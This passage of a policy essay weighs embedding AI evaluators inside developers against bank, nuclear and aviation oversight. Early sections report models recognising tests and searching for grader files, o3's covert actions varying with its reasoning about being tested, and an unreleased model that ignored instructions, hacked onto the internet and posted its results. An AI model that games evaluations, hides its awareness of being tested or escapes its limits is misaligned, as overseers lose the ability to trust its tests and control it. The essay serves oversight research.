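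Developers do not always work in that order. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 ended on 9 April 2026, and OpenAI added a section on safeguards for API users to the system card on 24 April, according to NeuronFeed. This is only a hint that some safeguards came late, because engineers may have finished the software before OpenAI added the section.

Other fixes can come even later. Anthropic found weaknesses in some areas of child safety in the models it launched in June. It dealt with them largely by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message, and left changes to training for future models. A company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, which helps when reviewers find a problem on the ninth day but also means the product can change after they have finished.

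### What deeper access adds

More time does not stop a model from recognising a test. Hobbhahn (2025), who runs Apollo Research, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that signs of such recognition rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" to find out how the test would score them.

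Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how reasoning about being tested affected the behaviour of o3, an OpenAI model. When the researchers removed passages of such reasoning from o3's chain of thought, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. In this experiment, a tester who relied on o3's unedited behaviour could have underestimated the rate of covert actions by almost half. Someone with ordinary API access could not have run the experiment, because it required changing the model's reasoning partway through.

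Reading the chain of thought is also not enough to tell whether a model recognises a test. Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview and found signs that it recognised a test in 6.5% of cases, but it said so in only 0.8%. A newer method, which translates a model's internal activity into text, found such signs 16% of the time when the model had said nothing about a test. The two methods may not measure quite the same thing, so the true rate is uncertain, but both suggest that reading only what the model writes misses most cases in which it recognises a test.

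Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have:

- the raw chain of thought
- the ability to train the model further
- versions with fewer safeguards
- the model's internal activity
- any tool the company uses to suppress a model's awareness of being tested

Its general rule is that outsiders should get the same access the company's own testers had, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also argue for looking inside models and discuss how to do so remotely without exposing the developer's secrets.

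A company could grant all of this to a visiting tester for ten days, but an embedded team has more time to learn how to use it. The team could develop its methods on earlier checkpoints, then apply them to the final model in the last two weeks. For a first trial, Apollo Research suggests choosing two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and sharing only the training data that came between them. The developer could also use an old training run whose secrets matter less.

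OpenAI has started to provide some of this access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's assessors can receive checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR's work will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) has a broader aim of closing the gap between what evaluators understand about the company's systems and what the company itself understands.

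### After the launch

A launch review, however thorough, covers the product as it stood that week. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists changes besides further training and new tools that could justify new tests, such as the developer letting the model read much longer documents. New software that other people build for running agents can also enable an old model to do things it couldn't do at launch.

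A safeguard can also fail to carry over to a new use. Anthropic's changes to the claude.ai system prompt protect people who use that website. A business that builds a children's tutor on the same model writes its own system prompt, and the launch reviewers may never have tested anything like it.

Embedded reviewers would know about the company's own changes in advance and could rerun only the tests that a change affects. If an update in the worked example required repeating a tenth of the original review, or 20 person-days of work, six people could finish in less than four working days. Visiting testers would first have to arrange access again. But if the company made one such update a month, the embedded team would spend 80 of its 480 person-days on products already in use, leaving less time for the next model. The team would also learn little about what customers build with the model unless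 it could see usage records.

### What to measure

The case for embedding would be much easier to judge if reviewers knew what share of their serious findings required the final model. Apollo Research argues that reviews during training can reveal things that later tests miss, but it doesn't count findings by stage.

Reviewers could work out the share in retrospect, because developers keep checkpoints. They would list every serious finding about a model and rerun the relevant test on its earlier versions. If an earlier version showed the same problem, reviewers could have found it sooner. Logs might show when faults in the company's procedures began. The remaining findings would be those that needed the final model. Reviewers should also count problems that appeared only in earlier versions, since a launch review would miss them.

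Publicly known incidents are a poor sample for judging how much final-model testing finds. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* discusses two cases that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. One was the break-in at Hugging Face. In the other, an unreleased model ignored instructions to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Both involved models the public never had, so they would suggest that final-model testing finds nothing. But companies usually fix the flaws such testing finds before anyone gets hurt, and those fixes rarely make the news.

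Reviewers would also need to record their hours, because the 30% limit in the example applies to the amount of work, not the number of findings. A tenth of the serious findings might take half the reviewers' time if they came from long attempts to break the safeguards. In that case, an embedded team would still need a later launch date.

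## Do inspectors on site find trouble and get it fixed?

An embedded team's extra months in a company help only if the team notices problems and somebody fixes them. Bank examiners have by far the longest record on both. There is less evidence on nuclear inspectors, who have had offices at American power plants since the late 1970s, but it includes a case in which inspectors worked for years at a plant with a fault that could have caused a serious accident.

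### How the Federal Reserve supervises a large bank

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own them. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2015) uses internal records of staff hours to describe how the New York Fed did its share of the Federal Reserve's supervision in 2014. All six authors worked at the New York Fed, and they set out to explain its supervision without judging whether it succeeded.

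Each of the largest firms had its own team, led by a senior officer who dealt directly with the chief executive and the board. The teams ranged from 9 to 21 people and averaged 13. An average of nine more specialists per firm covered particular risks, such as bad loans or a sudden loss of funding, bringing the total to about 22. The common estimate of 15 to 20 staff for each of the largest banks that year falls between these two counts. Until 2011 the specialists moved from bank to bank by project. The New York Fed then assigned many of them to a single firm each, and the share who spent at least two-thirds of their time on one institution rose from under 5% to over 30%.

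The team does not show the bank its plan for the year. Examiners can ask for any report the bank produces, and they receive so many that they mostly look for what has changed. They ask several managers the same question, because conflicting answers can be a sign of a problem. Monitoring and other routine work took about 60% of staff time on the largest firms. The rest went to closer study of single subjects, formal examinations, and comparisons across banks. One comparison was a yearly review of how 31 firms planned their capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. If the Fed objected to a firm's plan, it restricted the firm's dividends and share buybacks.

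The team also proposes a yearly rating. A committee with members from across the Federal Reserve approves the ratings of all the largest firms, typically at the same time, to keep them consistent. A low rating can block a merger or a new branch.

The Fed calls a supervisory finding a "matter requiring attention" or, if urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". The bank writes a plan to fix the problem, and examiners review it and later check whether the fix has worked and will last. If the bank stalls, the Fed can move to a confidential agreement and then to a public order with legal force, backed by fines and limits on growth. It can also go straight to the severe steps. The New York Fed's records for its most important firms show that it rarely used those steps from January 2011 to November 2014. The counts are rounded to the nearest ten.

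| Type of action | Issued | Closed by the end | Average time to close | Still open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finding | 1,340 | 680 | 1.4 years | 660 |
| Urgent finding | 160 | 110 | 1.0 years | 50 |
| Confidential agreement | 20 | Few or none | – | 20 |
| Formal action, usually public | 20 | 10 | 0.5 years | 10 |

Examiners evidently find many problems, with roughly 125 findings per firm in under four years across the 12 firms in this group. Fixing the problems takes longer. About half of the ordinary findings were still open at the end, and these were 1.7 years old on average. Some delay is sensible, since a bank may have to replace a computer system and examiners want to see that the repair lasts. But an AI developer can release several models in 1.4 years, so a finding about one model's safeguards could easily outlive the model. The records can't show what the examiners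 missed.

Supervisors can use most of these powers without being based at the bank. The New York Fed's teams spent about 90% of their hours on site in the decade before 2014, and about 55% in 2014. Eisenbach and colleagues explain that by then examiners could read a bank's internal systems remotely, and that the New York Fed was moving the teams back to its own offices so that they would share more information and stay more independent. British supervisors rely even less on being based at banks. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority works mainly from its own offices, through meetings, data and visits, and can require a bank to pay for a report by an outside expert.

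The range of penalties probably matters more than where examiners sit. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who led the Fed's work on bank regulation as a governor from 2009 to 2017, describes how supervision worked without that range. Under the banking law of the 1860s, the OCC's main legal remedy for a breach was to close the bank. This was often too drastic, so the OCC tolerated many breaches and used the threat of closure to get other changes. Congress added orders to stop unsafe practices in 1966 and fines in 1978. A supervisor of AI developers whose only power was to suspend a model would face the same problem the OCC did. The export controls on Claude Fable 5, which led Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone, were similarly blunt.

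Tarullo also supports one of the main arguments for required approval. Banks need permission for mergers, which are often urgent, and he thinks they may fix problems much more diligently around the time they apply.

### Does more attention make banks safer?

Supervisors spend the most time on large and risky banks, so a simple comparison could make supervision look harmful even if it helps. Two studies avoid this problem by looking at banks that received more or less attention for reasons unrelated to their own risk.

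The Federal Reserve has 12 districts, and each district's staff concentrate on its largest banks. A medium-sized bank can therefore be a priority in one district but get little attention in another that has several very large banks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) uses this difference. It matches each district's five largest banks with others that resemble them in size, complexity, types of lending and local market share but rank lower in their own districts. An early version of the study found that the top five got 15 to 50% more supervisory hours than banks of similar size elsewhere, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog.

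The share of loans in trouble was 15 to 25% lower at the banks that got more attention, and their earnings were steadier. By the study's estimate, 20% more supervisory hours went with 9 to 10% less volatile earnings, which made a bank safer by about as much as extra capital worth 1.5 to 2% would. The difference was greatest in downturns, when bank failures do the most damage. The closely watched banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

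Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that a bank that dominates its district may face weaker competition, which could also make it safer. They can't tell which of the examiners' activities made the difference, but they suspect that outside attention gives a bank's own risk managers more influence. If so, embedded evaluators could strengthen a developer's safety staff in the same way, even without the power to give orders. However, every bank in the study had a supervisor with legal powers, which may be why colleagues listened to the risk managers.

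The other study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018), examines what happened when most of the supervisors in one region left. The Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock supervised savings and loan associations (lenders that specialised in home mortgages) in five southern states. In 1983, within months of getting permission, it moved to Dallas to be closer to a large airport. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving. Only two field agents were left to cover almost 500 lenders. Examinations per lender fell by 28%, and many lasted less than a day.

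Kandrac and Schlusche compared the change in these lenders' behaviour with the change at lenders in the rest of the country, which operated under the same federal rules. Any difference between the two changes should then be the effect of losing the supervisors. They found that:

- Risky property investments rose by about 3.5 percentage points more, as a share of assets, on average. By the end of 1985 the gap was over 7 points.
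- Assets grew 15 to 21% faster.
- Reported capital improved slightly, but only because of accounting tricks. Without them, capital fell by about 1% of assets compared with lenders elsewhere.

The extra risk raised the odds of failure by an estimated 30%. Outside the district, 26% of such lenders failed, so the increase is about five percentage points, or roughly 24 additional failures, which cost the public insurance fund $5.4 billion. Failures in the district also cost more, partly because insolvent lenders stayed open longer.

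The effect remained when Kandrac and Schlusche left out Texas, where the oil boom might have explained it, and when they compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, neither of which depended much on oil. Commercial banks in the same district had different supervisors and showed no such change.

Early in 1986 the other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Enforcement actions rose 76% over the previous year's level, and the growth in extra risk stopped. The visitors had never worked with the lenders before, but they had legal powers and there were enough of them to do much of the job. This is evidence against the view that the main benefit of embedding is long acquaintance, though Kandrac and Schlusche think visitors who knew the lenders might have done even better.

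Both studies are good evidence that supervision reduces risk, but weaker evidence for embedding supervisors, because neither compares continuous supervision with frequent visits by the same number of people. The Little Rock case also concerns small lenders that had just gained the freedom to make risky loans, so a smaller cut in supervision at a large modern bank could have quite a different effect. AI developers may be more like those lenders than like large banks, since they too are moving quickly into new activities.

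### What examiners saw at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion, as investors put large sums into start-ups. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023, after a year of rising rates, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

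In its own review, the Federal Reserve (2023) mainly blamed the bank's managers and directors, but it also found two failures by its supervisors. They "did not fully appreciate the extent of the vulnerabilities" as the bank grew, and when they did find problems, they did too little to make the bank fix them quickly. Better access might fix the first failure but would do little for the second.

Examiners were slow to recognize and act on the bank's problems. Until 2021 the bank belonged to a group of smaller banks that got lighter supervision, and the larger team that took over had to get to know it. Examiners had rated its management satisfactory for years. They noted weaknesses in how it handled interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but did not issue a finding then. The bank's own model showed that it was breaking its internal limits, so in April 2022 the bank changed an assumption about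 how long depositors would stay. This lowered the measured risk, although the bonds were the same. Examiners issued a finding about the model in November 2022 and planned to lower the relevant rating, but rates had already risen steeply and most of the damage to the bonds was done.

The examiners could read the bank's model, and its bond holdings were in its public accounts, so access was hardly the problem. They underestimated a visible risk, as people did throughout the industry after more than a decade of low interest rates.

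Examiners recognised well before the bank failed that it was badly prepared for a sudden loss of deposits. In late 2021 they issued six findings on this. In May 2022 they issued three more, on the board, risk management and internal audit. That August they lowered the bank's rating and began to draft a confidential agreement that would have required improvements. They had still not finished it when the bank failed seven months later.

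By then the bank had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks. According to the New York Fed's figures, though, its largest firms had almost 60 each in late 2014, and most of them were in no danger. A supervisor can see from a long list of findings that a bank has work to do, but not which problem could destroy it within days.

The review gives several reasons for the delay. Supervisors wanted to agree with one another before acting, and they kept gathering evidence after they had enough to act. The bank also got extra time to adjust to the stricter standards for large banks. According to the review, a change in policy had also made supervisors less assertive. After Congress relaxed the rules for medium-sized banks in 2018, staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before they criticised one.

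The last reason is the most disputed. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, the blogger bankregblog calls the conclusions about supervisors' diminished role the review's most interesting but also its "most nebulous". Those conclusions rest largely on what staff told the reviewers. Michael Barr, who led the review, had become head of supervision in July 2022, so he was partly judging his predecessor's policy. The finding that supervisors acted too slowly is better supported, because the dates bear it out and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached a similar conclusion.

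An embedded evaluator could repeat this failure even with enough access and skill. It might report a problem in January, hear in March that a fix is on the way, and still be collecting examples in June to strengthen its case. Bank examiners at least had the power to issue an order, but they spent too long preparing a milder document.

### Why examiners hold back

Capture is one possible reason for such slowness. The best-known evidence comes from the New York Fed. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people, most of them staff. One recalled of the teams inside banks, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The interviewees described a culture in which examiners deferred to banks, avoided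 disagreeing with their superiors and watered down their conclusions until everyone could accept them.

These are impressions from a small group at one institution, soon after a disaster that many of them felt they should have prevented. They don't show that capture changed any particular decision. But much of what Beim heard was about the examiners' own employer. A supervisor who has to win over several layers of cautious managers may go easy on a bank without feeling any sympathy for it. Fourteen years later, the review of Silicon Valley Bank found the same habit of waiting for consensus at a different Reserve Bank.

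In 2019 the GAO examined how well the OCC protected its large-bank examiners from capture. It found useful safeguards, but also weaknesses in how the OCC recorded supervisory decisions and managed conflicts of interest. Poor records matter because a captured examiner mostly does harm by leaving things out. If nobody records that an examiner proposed a finding and a manager dropped it, a later reviewer can't ask why. The GAO did not measure how often capture occurred.

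Rotation is the usual remedy for capture. The Federal Reserve limits members of its dedicated teams to five years with one firm, but Eisenbach and colleagues found that since 2000 the New York Fed's lead supervisors had stayed for only 2.3 years on average. Chris Hughes's proposed limit of three years for lead examiners at AI companies would have changed little at the New York Fed. If capture can set in within three weeks, a limit of several years is far too long to prevent it. Rotation can still bring in someone who asks why an old problem remains open, but the typical lead supervisor leaves not long after the average finding closes.

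Better evidence comes from a different kind of rotation, in which federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a schedule fixed by law. In a 2014 study, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings the two gave the same bank. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and banks failed more often in states whose supervisors were more lenient. The researchers found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. They attributed the gap partly to concern for the local economy and partly to differences in resources.

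This suggests having two separate organisations examine the same question about an AI developer, at least occasionally. Disagreement between them would reveal leniency that neither could see in its own work. The comparison would be less useful if their staff had trained in the same small community of evaluators, or if both organisations depended on the developer's goodwill.

### Fewer examiners, narrower questions

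Tarullo thinks the failures of 2023 may reflect a lasting weakness. Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks. Decades ago supervisors effectively decided this, but detailed rules on capital and funding now largely determine it. Silicon Valley Bank and the two other large banks that failed that spring seem to have complied with most of those rules. Tarullo proposes that supervisors look for ways a bank becomes riskier than the rules intend while still obeying them.

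Supervisors can't observe a bank's risk of failure directly, the way an inspector can measure smoke from a factory, so rules have to rely on substitutes such as capital. Banks and AI developers are therefore less different in this respect than they may seem. Banks have better numbers, but their supervisors also have to infer risk from things they can measure.

Tarullo doubts that supervisors can currently do this job reliably. Examiners struggle to see inside a bank, and their superiors find it just as hard to see what the examiners are doing. Agencies respond by standardising the work with more procedures and layers of review, which discourages the independent judgement that supervision exists to provide. He notes that the problems at the failed banks persisted under agency heads appointed by both parties, so tougher leaders would not be enough. He thinks modest reforms might help a little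 and artificial intelligence may eventually be the best hope, though he accepts that this may seem fanciful.

The agencies have been cutting back. Tarullo cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from October 2025 that the Federal Reserve would reduce its supervision staff by 30%. The cut applied to the central office in Washington, while most examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks. Michelle Bowman, President Trump's pick for the Fed's vice chair for supervision, also told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on a bank's procedures and paperwork. The Fed changed its ratings so that a large bank can keep its "well managed" status despite a single poor mark.

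Bowman's main reason is that supervisors had lost sight of what makes banks fail. She points out that in early 2024 about two-thirds of large institutions had unsatisfactory ratings even though most met the Fed's expectations for capital and funding. She also cites Silicon Valley Bank as a case where supervisors focused too much on process and too little on the balance sheet.

The dates partly support her, because examiners criticised the bank's board and its audits six months before they issued a finding on its interest-rate model. But the six findings of late 2021 concerned a core financial risk, and supervisors were slow to enforce those as well. A narrower focus would help examiners see such risks sooner, but they would still need to act on them. Tarullo infers that supervision will fail when its leaders take a light-touch approach or sharply cut its resources.

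Bowman's approach would be hard to apply to AI. An examiner who ignores a bank's procedures can still study its loans, bonds and deposits. AI developers have no equivalent of a balance sheet for catastrophic risk, so procedures such as monitoring and access controls make up much of what an examiner could check.

In May 2026 the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cybersecurity examinations of the largest banks after Claude Mythos Preview had shown how quickly a model could find flaws in software. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that the agencies wanted to give banks time to strengthen their systems and that examiners were still in contact with them about the threat. The pause may well have been sensible, because the people who answer examiners' questions often also do the repairs. An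 embedded evaluator would face a similar choice during an incident, when its questions would be most useful but staff could least spare the time to answer them.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in 1978 and expanded the programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Most plants now have at least two. They walk through the plant, visit the control room, watch maintenance and tests, and read the operator's list of faults. They can go almost anywhere without notice. If something goes wrong at night, an inspector who lives nearby can be there within the hour. Inspectors do not run the plant, and the NRC's regional offices and headquarters make the major enforcement decisions.

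Before a nuclear plant can operate, the NRC must review its design and safety analysis and license it. Resident inspectors then check whether the operator keeps to that design and analysis. They therefore have a detailed, legally binding description of what the plant should look like when it is safe, which an embedded evaluator at an AI company lacks. Nuclear power offers no evidence that inspectors on site can replace approval, because American plants have always needed approval too.

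The NRC normally moves inspectors to another plant after seven years at most. This is longer than the Federal Reserve allows, perhaps because a reactor takes longer to learn and changes less. Researchers can't easily measure the inspectors' effect because there are no similar American plants without them. The best evidence about their limits comes from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor found a hole in it about the size of a football. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through a cracked fitting and eaten through roughly six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water fast, and the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems.

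The acid had been corroding the reactor lid for years. Rust-coloured particles kept clogging the filters of air monitors near the reactor. Acid deposits built up on cooling equipment, which staff had to clean repeatedly. During a shutdown in April 2000, the company's staff photographed reddish deposits running down from the lid. Resident inspectors knew of several of these signs and had access to the report with the photograph, but they did not realise what the signs meant together. Nobody could reach the lid while the reactor was running, so for most of each year being on site did not help anyone see it.

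The inspectors also depended on what the company said, and it had overstated to the NRC how thoroughly it checked the lid. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

Headquarters had a separate warning in 2001, when another plant found dangerous cracks in similar fittings. The NRC asked operators of vulnerable reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year, but Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until its next refuelling. NRC staff thought the plant probably had cracks and drafted an order to shut it down, but the agency let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the wish to spare the company expense had influenced this decision. Nobody at the agency knew about the hole when it accepted several more weeks of operation with a suspected crack, but an earlier shutdown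 would have revealed the hole sooner.

The NRC responded with better training on corrosion and more attention to problems that operators leave unsolved. Both measures address the trouble inspectors had connecting what they saw. AI evaluators would probably have the same trouble, because the early signs of a serious fault might be a missing log, an odd test score and a complaint from an engineer, each with an innocent explanation. A team that stays for years is more likely to connect these signs than a visitor, but it also has more time to get used to them, as happened at Davis-Besse, where clogged filters became a routine maintenance job.

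In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. The order also limits decisions on new reactors to 18 months and requires the agency to remove unnecessary burdens from its inspection programme. Supporters argue that American reactors have become much safer since the 1970s and that slow regulation has kept new ones from being built. They may be right about older plants, which inspectors know well, but new designs have no operating record. A faster review before licensing would therefore leave more problems for inspectors to find afterwards, while the agency is looking for ways to inspect less.

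## How aviation oversees aircraft already in service

Like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve a design before anyone can use it. But after approval, the FAA learns mostly from reports about aircraft in service, and much less from inspectors at the manufacturer. Aviation therefore shows how far a regulator can oversee a product continuously without placing many people inside the company that makes it.

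### From certificate to flight data

A manufacturer first needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of an aircraft's design. Boeing applied for an amended type certificate for the 737 MAX in January 2012, according to the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, and the FAA granted it in March 2017. The amended certificate treated the MAX as a new version of a 1960s jet, so the review concentrated on what had changed. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

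The FAA calls its work after certification "continued operational safety". It is needed because a test programme of a few thousand flight hours is unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in a million hours.

Manufacturers have a legal duty to report such failures under 14 CFR 21.3, which ARSA (2023), a trade association for aircraft repair firms, reproduces in its training material. The holder of a type certificate must tell the FAA about any failure, malfunction or defect that has caused one of a list of dangerous events, such as a fire or an engine failure. It must do so within 24 hours of determining that the event occurred. In the FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements*, the manufacturer first investigates an event and decides whether it must report it. A company that investigates slowly can therefore report long after the event and still meet the deadline.

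Airlines send the FAA their own reports, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to hide a recurring failure. Federal regulations require small commuter and charter operators to include details such as the part involved and the apparent cause, which might be wear, a design deficiency or a staff mistake.

Other information comes from voluntary programmes. Many airlines collect data from the recorders on thousands of ordinary flights and look for warning signs such as unstable landing approaches. Pilots and mechanics can also report their own mistakes, either through a programme at their airline or to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. The FAA generally agrees not to punish people for what they report, except for crimes and deliberate violations, and so learns about near misses that nobody is required to report. The public sees mostly pooled results with the names removed.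 Like bank supervision, aviation accepts some loss of openness so that people will report candidly.

### Estimating the risk

FAA engineers screen these reports for problems that could affect other aircraft. The FAA's *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023), an order to its own staff, covers this work over a product's whole life. If an event looks serious, engineers estimate the risk to the fleet and take the result to a Corrective Action Review Board, a group of FAA officials who consider how to respond.

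For airliners, the engineers use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). Its basic formula, set out in the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), multiplies how often a failure occurs per flight hour by the chance that it leads to a particular outcome and by the severity of that outcome. For a whole fleet, a simple version is:

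*Expected fatal crashes = number of aircraft × hours each one flies × failures per hour × chance that a failure causes a fatal crash*

Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, a valve fails once in a million hours, and one failure in 50 causes a crash. The fleet flies 3 million hours a year, so engineers should expect three failures a year and about one crash every 17 years.

Engineers then compare the risk with a threshold. For a new design, the FAA expects a failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The valve would destroy an aircraft 20 times in that many hours. The FAA has separate guidelines for aircraft already in service, which help it decide whether a condition is unsafe and how urgently to correct it.

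Only the FAA's Administrator can decide to ground a fleet, and the National Academies found that engineers had no specific threshold for recommending it. The Academies also found that the agency based decisions on single best estimates, with little allowance for uncertainty, and had only one recognised expert in the method. A single estimate can be badly wrong when one of the numbers in the formula is a guess, and the chance that a failure kills someone is often the hardest number to know.

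### How a directive works

The FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it decides that owners must inspect, repair or ground an aircraft, or that pilots must fly it differently. The eCFR's *Part 39* requires the agency to find first that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design.

The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive and invites comments. If the danger is too urgent for that, the agency can issue the directive first and take comments later. In an emergency, it sends the directive straight to owners and operators.

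Anyone who flies an aircraft that doesn't meet a directive breaks the law, and each flight is a separate violation. Owners record the work in maintenance logs, which FAA inspectors can check, and the agency can impose fines or suspend an airline's right to operate. According to the GPO, the government's publishing office, the FAA may reinspect any civil aircraft at any time. American directives bind only operators under American jurisdiction, but other countries' regulators usually adopt them for aircraft designed in the United States.

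### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

The fault in the MAX was in the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor, could activate repeatedly, and did not appear in the pilots' manuals.

The FAA's engineers knew little about the MCAS software. The agency first reserved the right to review it, but late in the certification process it left the final approval to Boeing. Insurance Journal (2020), summarising a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, says the FAA's certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the first crash.

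The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX and reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the MCAS flight-control system activated by mistake in a simulator in 2012. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted the danger of such a slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA.

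At least four of the people who worked on those documents or received copies were "authorized representatives", Boeing employees whom the FAA allows to act on its behalf. They had better access than most embedded evaluators are likely to get, but the committee found no evidence that any of them passed on the test result. In a 2021 audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not give such staff enough independence. The case shows the risk of relying on a company's own safety team, as the White House Accord partly does for AI.

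In August 2017, with the MAX already in service, Boeing realised that a warning light meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft. It planned to fix this in 2020 and did not tell the FAA or its customers about the fault until after the first crash.

### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

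Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive the next day. The directive warned that a false sensor reading could push the nose down repeatedly and told crews to follow an existing checklist, which included switching off the motor that moved the tail surface. Neither document named MCAS. By then the FAA had decided that the permanent fix was to redesign the software. On 27 November a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the redesign might take about six weeks.

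FAA engineers finished their risk estimate on 3 December. They expected that, unless Boeing fixed the software, more than 15 further fatal crashes would kill over 2,900 people during the life of the fleet. They assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly.

The House committee says these crashes would happen over 30 years, or about one every two years. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives 45 years. Both figures could be right if each aircraft flies for 30 years and Boeing delivers the fleet over 15 years.

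A review board discussed the estimate on 11 December, and the MAX kept flying. Between the two crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more, which brought the fleet to 387.

On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated wrongly on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed all 157 people on board. Boeing had aimed to have the redesigned software ready by 12 April. China grounded the MAX first, other countries followed, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March.

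### Why the FAA waited

The decision to keep flying is easier to defend than the estimate of 15 crashes suggests, because the FAA did not plan to accept that risk for 30 years. It expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, and the risk until then was much smaller, at least on the FAA's assumptions.

A rough estimate of this risk assumes that each of the 4,800 aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. The fleet would then fly 432 million hours, and 15.4 crashes would be about 36 per billion hours. About 400 aircraft flying at the same rate would log 800,000 hours from December 2018 to July 2019. The table shows how much the result depends on the pilots. Only the one-in-100 assumption and the lifetime estimate in the first row come from the FAA.

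| Share of pilots who fail to respond correctly | Expected crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash before the July fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 3% |
| 1 in 20 | 77 | 13% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 25% |

Under the FAA's assumption, there was about a 3% chance of another crash before the fix. If one pilot in 10 failed to respond, the chance was one in four. Officials could have found a 3% chance tolerable for a few months, though many passengers would probably have disagreed.

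The committee thought the FAA had been far too optimistic about pilots, given what had happened to Boeing's test pilot. The FAA apparently did not know about that test, but it had another reason for doubt. MCAS had also activated by mistake on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which landed safely, so one of the two known failures had ended in a crash. If only one pilot in 100 failed to respond correctly, the chance of at least one crash in two failures was 2%. Two flights are a tiny sample, and the directive may have prepared later crews better, but the evidence still should have made engineers doubt the one-in-100 assumption.

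Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told the committee's staff that the design relied on pilots to intervene and that he was not familiar with the details of the risk estimate. In February 2019, he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off". The committee never established which senior officials had seen the risk estimate, because the FAA refused to say. Only the Administrator could ground the fleet, so an alarming estimate was of little use if it stayed with a review board in Seattle. The findings at Silicon Valley Bank were similarly of little use while supervisors were still drafting an agreement.

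The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report and judged these decisions with hindsight. The report's main facts are still hard to dispute because they come largely from the FAA's and Boeing's own records.

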